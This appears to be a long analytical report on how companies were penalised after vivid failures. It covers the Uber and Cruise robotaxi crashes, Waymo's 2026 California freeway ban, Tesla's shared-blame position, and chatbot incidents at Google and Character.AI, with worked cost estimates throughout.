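Measuring lasting improvement requires knowing how often the same kind of failure happened before and after the fix, relative to how much people used the product. Kalaignanam and colleagues could measure this for cars because the government records accidents and carmakers' sales are public. Chatbot companies rarely publish comparable figures, and the pauses that AI laboratories announced in 2026 are too recent to judge. Robotaxis fail in public, so it is easier to notice when a problem comes back, as Waymo's did in construction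 zones.

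## Why did Uber and Cruise lose their robotaxi businesses after a crash?

Uber and Cruise are the strongest examples of a company losing a whole business after one vivid incident. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in 2023, and both companies later gave up developing robotaxis. Each time, a public authority suspended the company within about three weeks. But each business continued for another year or more, until its parent company stopped funding it for reasons that had almost nothing to do with passengers.

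### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

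The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because the company worried that false alarms would make the cars brake violently. By the end of that second the car could no longer avoid hitting the pedestrian, and in that situation it was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually instead of braking fully. Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber turned it off whenever the car drove itself.

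The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up only a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber put two employees in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut the number to one so that it could run more cars. Other developers, including Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. It rarely checked recordings from its driver-facing cameras, although the few checks it made in the year before the crash caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

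Uber already had good reason to fear that a fatal crash could end its robotaxi business. A second employee in each car would have been a simple precaution, but managers didn't pay for one until someone had died.

### How Uber left the business

Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. In December 2018 it resumed testing in Pittsburgh with two employees in each car. Volvo's emergency braking was switched on, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed Herzberg.

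These were real improvements, but Uber's testing programme was also much smaller. Before the crash, Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe alone and drove them at up to 45 miles per hour. At the time of the NTSB report, twenty months after the crash, it was testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

The legal consequences were modest. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. The employee behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

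Investors didn't think the crash had destroyed the business either. In April 2019, a year after the crash, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

Then the pandemic sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides. In 2020 the company cut about a quarter of its staff and came under pressure to show a profit, while the self-driving unit was still losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In December it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invest $400 million in Aurora. In return it got about 26% of Aurora's shares and no cash.

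The crash probably made the sale more likely, since it stopped Uber's road testing for nine months and slowed the work after that. But it was not the only cause, because the business raised $1 billion after the crash and lasted nearly 33 months.

### The crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had walked into a San Francisco crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

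According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the robotaxi moved again because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which a car should usually clear the road. Dan Luu, a blogger who published detailed notes on the later investigation, records that Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet in such cases. This one stopped early because a wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software classified the spinning as a sensor failure.

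### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise and its parent, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff. It is unusually candid for a company-funded report, but the firm interviewed no regulators.

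More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company first met with officials on the morning of 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings that morning, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In the afternoon, the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. Their officials noticed the car move a second time, asked about it and had Cruise replay the video as many as half a dozen times.

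| Authority | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October | When Cruise gave it the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Interrupted video, and a written report that left out the dragging | 3 October |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Interrupted video, by Cruise's account | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |

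The DMV disputes part of this, saying the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the robotaxi first stopped. Quinn Emanuel searched Cruise's computers but couldn't determine for certain which video the DMV had seen.

Cruise treated journalists worse. It showed them a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and kept showing it that day after managers knew the car had dragged her. When Forbes asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise declined to comment and stood by its original statement.

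Fear of bad publicity seems to have caused much of this. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders became fixated on correcting them. "We are under siege," one vice-president wrote to a colleague that night. This fear, which is supposed to make companies careful, led executives to focus on the headlines and neglect what regulators needed to know.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It reasoned that a company planning a cover-up would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith (2024) argues that Cruise did mislead the public, and that at some point this became intentional.

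In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The false record was the written report that left out the dragging. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what each employee intended, but it's hard to reconcile with the law firm's milder conclusion.

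### The suspension and the fines

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: that the cars were unsafe because they might respond badly after a collision with a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. The suspension had no fixed length, but Cruise could still test with a human driver on board.

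Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city. On 2 November it recalled 950 units of its driving system. Cruise and GM owned all the cars, so the recall was a software update. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, and the company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

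By January 2024, 11 employees who had some part in the briefings had left Cruise, and the company had cut 24% of its staff. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and other senior executives left.

The financial penalties were tiny by comparison. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). NHTSA's *Consent Order* added a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports, and the criminal case ended with a $500,000 fine and three years of supervision instead of a trial. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 but paid $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, based on $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information.

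| Paid to | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|
| The injured woman | $8 million | Her injuries |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal government, criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report |
| CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information |

The four payments total about $10.1 million. GM's accounts show that Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash, or roughly $7 million a day, so the payments equaled less than two days of ordinary losses. The three public penalties, about $2.1 million together, were for what Cruise had failed to report, not for running over the woman or dragging her.

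### Why General Motors stopped paying

GM kept Cruise open after the suspension. In 2024 it planned to invest another $850 million so that Cruise could resume testing, according to EVMagz, and GM's stake rose from about 79% to about 90%.

In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and moved Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for private cars. The announcement did not mention the crash. Reuters reported in *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016 and was also cutting back its plans for electric vehicles.

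A company may prefer to blame the market rather than its own conduct, and in Cruise's case the two causes are hard to separate. Cruise spent more than a year without driverless service while its main rival, Waymo, expanded. The market would have been competitive anyway, but the suspension put Cruise further behind.

The crash cost GM the value of Cruise's future business, minus what GM would still have had to spend to build it. The $10 billion also doesn't measure that loss, because GM had spent most of it before the crash and would not have recovered it by keeping Cruise open.

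Suppose GM had seen a 30% chance of building a robotaxi business worth $30 billion, and expected to spend another $6 billion on the attempt. The chance would be worth $9 billion, so Cruise would be worth $3 billion to GM after the spending. If a suspension after a crash halved the chance, a 15% chance would be worth only $4.5 billion, less than the $6 billion still to spend. GM would then close the business, and the crash would have cost it the $3 billion that Cruise had been worth.

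If the chance had been only 22% to begin with, Cruise would have been worth $600 million, and closing it would have cost GM a fifth as much. The closure would have looked just as dramatic from outside, but a parent company has much less reason to pay for safety when the business it could lose is barely worth continuing.

### What ended the two businesses

| | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the pedestrian | Death | Serious injury |
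| From crash to suspension | 8 days | 22 days |
| Misleading regulators | No such finding by the NTSB | Admitted a false report |
| Passengers at the time | None | Yes |
| From crash to exit | Nearly 33 months | 14 months |

Customers could not have ended either business. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before Herzberg died. Cruise's passengers had only three weeks to leave before the suspension, and for the first few days the public didn't know about the dragging. Some might have left if the service had continued.

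Neither victim was a customer, but the authorities could act for them within weeks because Uber and Cruise needed official permission to use the roads. Chatbot companies generally don't need official permission to operate.

The severity of the physical harm doesn't explain why the two companies fared differently. Uber's car killed someone, mainly through failings by Uber and its employee, yet Uber was testing again within nine months. Cruise's car injured someone whom another driver had already hit, and Cruise never got its driverless service back. We would expect this if concealment made the punishment worse. But the companies also faced different authorities five years apart, and Uber resumed testing only with human drivers on board, which the DMV never barred Cruise from doing.

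### Would full disclosure have saved Cruise?

The timing of the suspension is better evidence about the role of concealment. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise 11 days later. On 16 October, a DMV official was still talking to Cruise about settling the matter before moving on to the company's expansion plans. A week later, a consultant with contacts in the governor's office warned Cruise that the DMV was angry because it believed it had not seen the whole video. Quinn Emanuel said Cruise had brought the suspension on itself.

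The DMV had also responded more mildly to an earlier crash. After a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet while the agency investigated.

Still, the order's first ground concerned the cars themselves and would have applied even if Cruise had told the DMV everything on the first morning. The DMV wanted answers on eight points before lifting the suspension. Only two concerned disclosure, and most of the others concerned the cause of the crash and how Cruise had made its cars and procedures safer. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that there had also been several other recent crashes and growing public opposition.

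If Cruise had fully disclosed what happened, regulators would probably have reduced its fleet or suspended it briefly. It had a software fix within a month, and its argument that another driver had caused the original collision would have been more credible.

Harsh punishment for concealment can be useful, because regulators depend on what companies tell them. Suppose disclosing a crash leads to a pause that costs a company $200 million, while hiding it costs $3 billion if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. Hiding the crash saves money on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 7%. Cruise's chance was far higher, because its crash happened in the middle of San Francisco, with emergency crews at the scene and more than 100 employees informed. A chatbot company that notices a harmful pattern in its private records may be much more likely to keep it secret successfully.

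This kind of punishment also encourages honesty more than safety. Another robotaxi company could reasonably conclude from Cruise's experience that it should report every crash in full, without deciding to spend more on preventing crashes.

### Would profits have saved either company?

No robotaxi company was making a profit at the time. If Cruise had been profitable, GM would have had little reason to close it, and Uber probably wouldn't have paid $400 million to part with a unit that made money. A richer or more patient parent might have kept funding either business despite the losses, as Alphabet did with Waymo, which also lost money for years.

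The closure of a third company, Argo AI, shows how much the money mattered. Argo, which developed self-driving cars for Ford and Volkswagen, shut down in October 2022 without a comparable crash. Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous cars were still a long way off. If an Argo car had killed someone in 2021, the closure would now look like another case of one crash destroying a business.

The Uber and Cruise cases show that a company can quickly lose its permission to operate after a single crash, and that hiding the facts can make this worse. We can't tell from them how often a crash ends a business that would otherwise have survived, partly because people remember these two companies for closing their robotaxi businesses. Finding out would require following every robotaxi company that had a serious crash, including those that carried on, and comparing them with similar companies that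 had none.

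## Do the penalties on Waymo and Tesla match the danger of their cars?

Uber and Cruise each lost permission to operate after one of their cars badly hurt someone. In November 2026, California barred Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest US robotaxi service, from the state's freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the incidents that led to the ban. On city streets, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Tesla, which sells driver-assistance software and runs robotaxis, is harder to judge because a human driver often shares the blame when one of its cars crashes.

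### Two freeway pauses in one year

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, cited 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into closed work zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May 2026 alone (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). One passenger wrote that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, and that he had felt "utterly helpless" (quoted in Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

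Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026). The recall was a software update that changed how the cars recognised road scenes and chose routes (Talk 650 KSTE, *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active work zone on a closed stretch of US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The video spread widely.

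On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency stressed that the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after restrictions and fixes that followed similar incidents on 18 May. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the same day it stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). In early December it still had no date for resuming them.

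Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. It recalled 3,067 cars because they failed to stop for buses that were picking up or dropping off children, but the violations continued, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had fixed the problem.

### What the order may have cost

Waymo does not seem to have lost its customers, and it still provides about half a million rides a week on city streets. The penalty came mainly from a regulator, and we can't measure its size from Alphabet's share price because Waymo is a small part of the company.

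Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. If the order delayed the whole business by three months, it would cost about $3 billion at a discount rate of 10%. That is a rough upper limit, and the true cost should be much smaller because the order covers only freeways. But even a tenth of that $3 billion would be about thirty times what Cruise paid in fines and compensation.

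Waymo also had a setback in Washington, D.C., where the city council split 3–3 in November on whether to allow driverless testing. The freeway incidents may have influenced the vote, but a city can have other reasons to keep robotaxis out.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver. The table shows how many crashes they had and how many Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

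| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |

These figures count every crash in which a Waymo was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, so it would be difficult for the company to leave out serious ones. For human drivers, Waymo uses police records and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties, then makes two adjustments.

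One adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that aren't reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%. The estimate for serious injuries doesn't include it.

The other adjustment is for location. Waymo does much of its driving in dense areas, where people crash more often, so it gives those areas more weight when calculating the human crash rate. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a comparison with the average American driver would be misleading.

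The figure for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so the comparison shows that Waymo is safer than the traffic it replaces, but not that it is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Insurance claims suggest that the age of the cars explains little of the gap. In a 25-million-mile study that Waymo cites, its cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

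Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison between Waymo and human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 in the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would still have about a 7% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths separately.

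### Whether old miles are a guide to new software

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that Waymo's cars and software keep changing. He told Sataua (2026), for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

Waymo's updates allow a partial check of whether its newer software is as safe as the old. By March 2026, its cars had been in 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). By June the figure was 841. The cars therefore avoided about 134 injury crashes in the second quarter, when human drivers would have had roughly 160. That reduction of a little over 80% is about the same as the overall figure. The reduction in serious crashes rose slightly, from 92%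 at 170 million miles to 95% at 271 million. The newer software therefore seems to be at least as safe as the old on city streets, though the quarterly estimate is approximate because it comes from subtracting rounded totals.

Reimer's objection is stronger for kinds of driving that the data don't cover. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars haven't yet driven enough miles on them. In the second quarter, its cars kept driving into freeway work zones, a problem no one could have foreseen from its city record, which was as good as ever.

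The safety record and the DMV's order are therefore compatible, because Waymo can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still be dangerous in freeway work zones. The DMV restricted only the driving that lacked a good safety record.

### Anger over a cat

Public reactions often match the danger less precisely. In October 2025 a Waymo allegedly ran over KitKat, a much-loved cat in San Francisco, and people called for the company to take its cars off the road. A columnist at Semafor argued that a human driver would have caused much less outrage. He also thought that Waymo could be shut down if it were responsible for a single death, and that the rollout had taken so long because Google knew this.

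If he is right, fear of one vivid incident has made at least one company very careful. That gives some support to the argument that such incidents motivate companies to be safe, although a columnist's view of Google's motives is not strong evidence. His view also doesn't fit well with Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, in which people often forgave an algorithm more readily than a person. But those participants were reading about a company's mistake, while San Franciscans were reacting to the death of an animal that many of them knew.

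Waymo drives more than four million miles a week. At the crash rates it reports, that means about 12 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. Nobody can identify the people who escaped injury, so no one campaigns on their behalf. Waymo gets little reward for preventing these crashes beyond lower insurance claims and whatever customers will pay for a safer ride.

Suspending the whole service for a month because of the cat could have led to about 50 more injury crashes if human drivers had replaced every mile. The real number would be lower, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed home.

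### Tesla and the driver's share of the blame

When a Waymo causes a crash, there is no driver to blame, so responsibility falls on the company. Tesla's driver-assistance software can steer and brake, but the person behind the wheel has to supervise it, so after a crash Tesla can argue that the driver should have been watching the road. After a crash in Tempe, prosecutors similarly charged the Uber employee behind the wheel and not the company.

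Suppose a driverless-car company and a driver-assistance company each sell a service whose cars cause $100 million of harm a year, and each could prevent 40% of that harm with a $10 million safeguard. If the driverless-car company pays for all the harm, the safeguard saves it $40 million, so the company buys the safeguard. If courts and the public blame drivers for 80% of the harm caused by the driver-assistance company's cars, the safeguard saves that company only $8 million, so the company doesn't buy it.

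It can make sense to hold drivers partly responsible, because watching the road takes little effort and prevents crashes. But a company can predict that some drivers will stop watching when a car mostly drives itself, as some of Uber's paid test drivers did. The company, not the driver, chooses how closely the car monitors the driver and what the advertising leads buyers to expect.

Regulators also have less immediate power over driver assistance. The DMV could restrict Waymo within days because Waymo needs its permission to run cars without drivers. A paper from the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only autonomous-vehicle company with a permit to deploy in the state. Since 2026, California's emergency officials have also been able to order a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and the company may lose its permit if its cars disobey, according to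 California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Software that assists a human driver doesn't need a driverless permit, so officials would have to stop it by other means, such as a recall or a court case, which usually take longer.

Tesla's robotaxis differ because they have no driver to share the blame. Faisal reports that Tesla has expanded quickly in Texas and Florida and recently overtook Waymo in robotaxis registered in Texas. This growth could mean that Tesla faces weaker safety pressure, or that it can build cars faster.

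A fair comparison of how dangerous the two companies' cars are would have to count crashes in the same way. One common error is to compare a company's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile. An average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so this makes the company look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Another error is to ignore the type of road. If owners use driver assistance mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, the software may look safe even if it prevents no crashes. Researchers must also decide whether to count a crash against the software if the driver took over a second before the impact.

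Shared blame and weaker permit powers are reasons to expect Tesla to pay for a smaller share of the harm its cars cause than Waymo does, but they don't prove it. Whether Tesla does pay for a smaller share depends on how many people its cars have injured, how much of that harm the software caused, and what courts, regulators and customers have made the company pay.

### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

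Too large a penalty can lead to more deaths if it keeps driverless cars that would be safer than human drivers off the road. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, compared releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly better than human drivers with waiting until they were far better. According to Semafor's summary, they estimated that early release could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years.

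A simplified example shows why. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on roads where robotaxis could replace them all at once. Robotaxis released today would be 10% safer than people, and would improve steadily until they were 90% safer after 15 years. They would save an average of 500 lives a year, or 7,500 in total. If everyone waited 15 years for the better cars, those 7,500 people would die. After that, the two policies would save the same number of lives each year.

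In the first year, though, the robotaxis would kill about 900 people. Each death could be a vivid incident with a victim and a company to blame, while the 100 people saved would never know they had been saved. A company that expected to lose its business over any one of these deaths would not release the cars.

Public anger can also be a reason to wait. Suppose after two years the deaths led to a ban that lasted until year 20. The early release would have saved about 300 lives before the ban. A company that waited until year 15 would save 4,500 by year 20, assuming its safer cars were not banned. A developer that wants to save as many lives as possible may therefore have to be more careful than a simple comparison with human drivers would suggest.

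The argument for early release also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers when they are released. Waymo has good evidence of this for city streets but not for freeways, so RAND's estimate is a strong objection to shutting down Waymo's whole service but a much weaker one to the DMV's order. Reimer would set a higher standard than RAND's early-release scenario, and told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for companies to expand.

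### What harmless work-zone entries reveal

The best defence of the DMV's order is that a car entering a closed work zone is a near miss, an event that could have caused great harm but caused little or none. The 13 cases that NHTSA cited and the three cars on 5 November make 16 such entries. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the chance that an entry causes a serious crash could be one in several thousand or as high as about one in six. At the higher rate, 16 harmless entries in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

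Whether the pause is worthwhile depends heavily on that chance. Suppose Waymo would otherwise drive a million freeway miles a week, with 0.8 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. A six-month pause would then cause about 21 extra injury crashes. If each did $100,000 of harm, the pause would cause about $2 million of harm. At the rate seen in April and May, Waymo's cars would have entered about 39 work zones in those six months. If one entry in 200 killed a worker, and society valued preventing a death at $10 million, the pause would prevent about $2 million of harm.

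| Chance that an entry kills someone | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm caused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about $20 million | about $2 million |
| 1 in 200 | about $2 million | about $2 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | about $0.2 million | about $2 million |

Several facts suggest the danger is high. Freeway traffic is fast, and road workers have little protection. Waymo's cars also share software, so a fault in one is likely to be a fault in thousands. We can't infer much about other drivers when one person drives through a line of cones, but when three Waymos enter the same closure on the same day, the next one may well do it too. The problem had also returned after Waymo said it was fixed, so the DMV had less reason to trust the company's assurances.

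However, a car that fails to recognise a closed lane may still detect a worker standing in it and stop. Waymo's cars injure very few pedestrians on city streets. Records of each car's speed, how close it came to anyone and whether it braked would show how much danger the cars posed to workers. Waymo's cars collect this kind of data, and the DMV could ask for it before lifting the order.

Penalties for near misses can make a company fix a danger before it kills someone, which matters most when the possible crash is rare and severe. They also give the company a reason not to report near misses, so a regulator may learn more if it is lenient about those the company reports promptly.

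## What have chatbot companies lost after their best-known failures?

Waymo lost access to California's freeways within days because it needs a permit to use them. Chatbot companies generally don't need such a permit, so most of their punishment has to come from investors, customers and courts. Investors have reacted most sharply to two Google failures that injured nobody, while ChatGPT kept gaining users after families blamed it for deaths.

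### Google's two embarrassments

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its new rival to ChatGPT, with a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture years earlier. *RealHarm*, a study of chatbot failures by Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports that the mistake contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Google's parent, Alphabet.

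Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% on 8 February, while the US market fell about 1%. The abnormal return was therefore between −6% and −7%, too large to be ordinary daily variation. But the day before, Microsoft had demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and Google's own presentation on the 8th disappointed many viewers. Investors may have cared more about whether Google was falling behind than about one wrong answer.

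If so, the loss gave Google a reason to hurry. Bard had no public users to lose yet, and Google released it to the public six weeks later. By May, Alphabet's share price was higher than before the mistake, though other news had also affected it.

A year later Gemini, Bard's successor, drew historical figures as the wrong race, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February 2024 and took about six months to bring the feature back. On 26 February Alphabet's shares fell more than 4%, cutting its market value by roughly $80 billion, while the market barely moved.

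These losses were far larger than any harm the two mistakes caused. They gave Google a strong reason to check its advertisements and test its image generator for embarrassing results, but much less reason to look for bad advice in private conversations, which no investor would see.

### Small bots that closed and big products that stayed

Le Jeune and colleagues, who work for the AI-testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 harmful conversations. The main harm to the organisation that ran the chatbot was reputational in almost 90% of cases, legal in just over 10%, and financial in only two cases, including Bard's.

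Le Jeune and colleagues rated about a fifth of the reputational cases as severe, and the organisation often took the chatbot offline. They counted a case as severe if it drew bad coverage in major international media, even if no customer left. Their "reputation damage" is therefore closer to bad press than to a reputational penalty.

They also relied on failures that someone had made public, as they acknowledge. Suppose chatbots cause 10,000 harmful failures in a year and journalists report 100 of them. If 90 of those embarrass the company, the rate of reputational damage is 90% among reported failures but could be as low as 0.9% among all failures. The collection also excludes failures where no substantial part of the conversation is public, so it misses most bad advice that people receive in private.

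Even among these publicised failures, 69% led to no change in how the chatbot operated. Companies patched the chatbot in 19% of cases and shut it down in 12%. Popchanovska and colleagues found some response in 71% of news articles about AI incidents, but they counted apologies and denials as responses.

The chatbots that closed were mostly small additions to some other business:

- The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, which had given dieting advice to people seeking help.
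- The parcel company DPD disabled part of its British customer-service bot after it swore at a customer.
- A Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, removed a bot that had agreed to sell a car for a dollar.

Microsoft also withdrew Tay, an experimental bot that had denied the Holocaust, in 2016.

Closing a small bot costs a company little. Suppose a bot saves a delivery company $500,000 a year but has a 20% yearly chance of causing another embarrassment that would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the company does better without the bot. A company that earns billions from its chatbot would lose far more by closing it than by suffering the same embarrassment, so it corrects the problem and keeps the chatbot running.

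In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the computer-written summaries above its search results, included advice to put glue on pizza. Le Jeune and colleagues list this among the severe cases in RealHarm, alongside Tessa and Tay. Google cut back the feature, corrected it and then expanded it, and by July 2025 it had more than two billion monthly users. The shutdowns in RealHarm are therefore weak evidence that a failure could end a company's main product.

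### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the widely reported death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had died by suicide earlier that year after forming an attachment to one of the company's chatbots.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case, and the court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). They also agreed in principle to settle with families in other states. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies disclosed no terms and admitted no liability. Secret terms weaken a settlement as a deterrent because other chatbot companies can't tell how much a similar death would cost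 them.

There is little sign that users left Character.AI over the deaths. The Decoder reported that it had 20 million monthly users while several suits were under way, and that the average user chatted for 80 minutes a day. In October 2026 state attorneys general told a court that the company had more than 20 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states may have been repeating an old figure, so the number could have fallen since the earlier report.

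On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it listed high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the bankruptcy papers also show the company was rapidly using up its cash.

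As with Cruise, it's hard to say how much the failure contributed to the collapse. Lawsuits can scare off the investors a loss-making company depends on, but a profitable Character.AI might have survived the lawsuits. The company had also banned users under 18 from open-ended chats in late 2025. Minors held about 2.1 million of its more than 21 million US accounts, so it probably lost a modest share of its users through the ban, unless minors were the heaviest users or many had given a false age.

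*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the opening bid for the company was $10 million in cash, plus taking on some of its liabilities. The cash comes to about 50 cents for each monthly user. If injured families and other creditors had valid claims of $100 million, it would cover at most a tenth, and the company would be judgment-proof for the rest.

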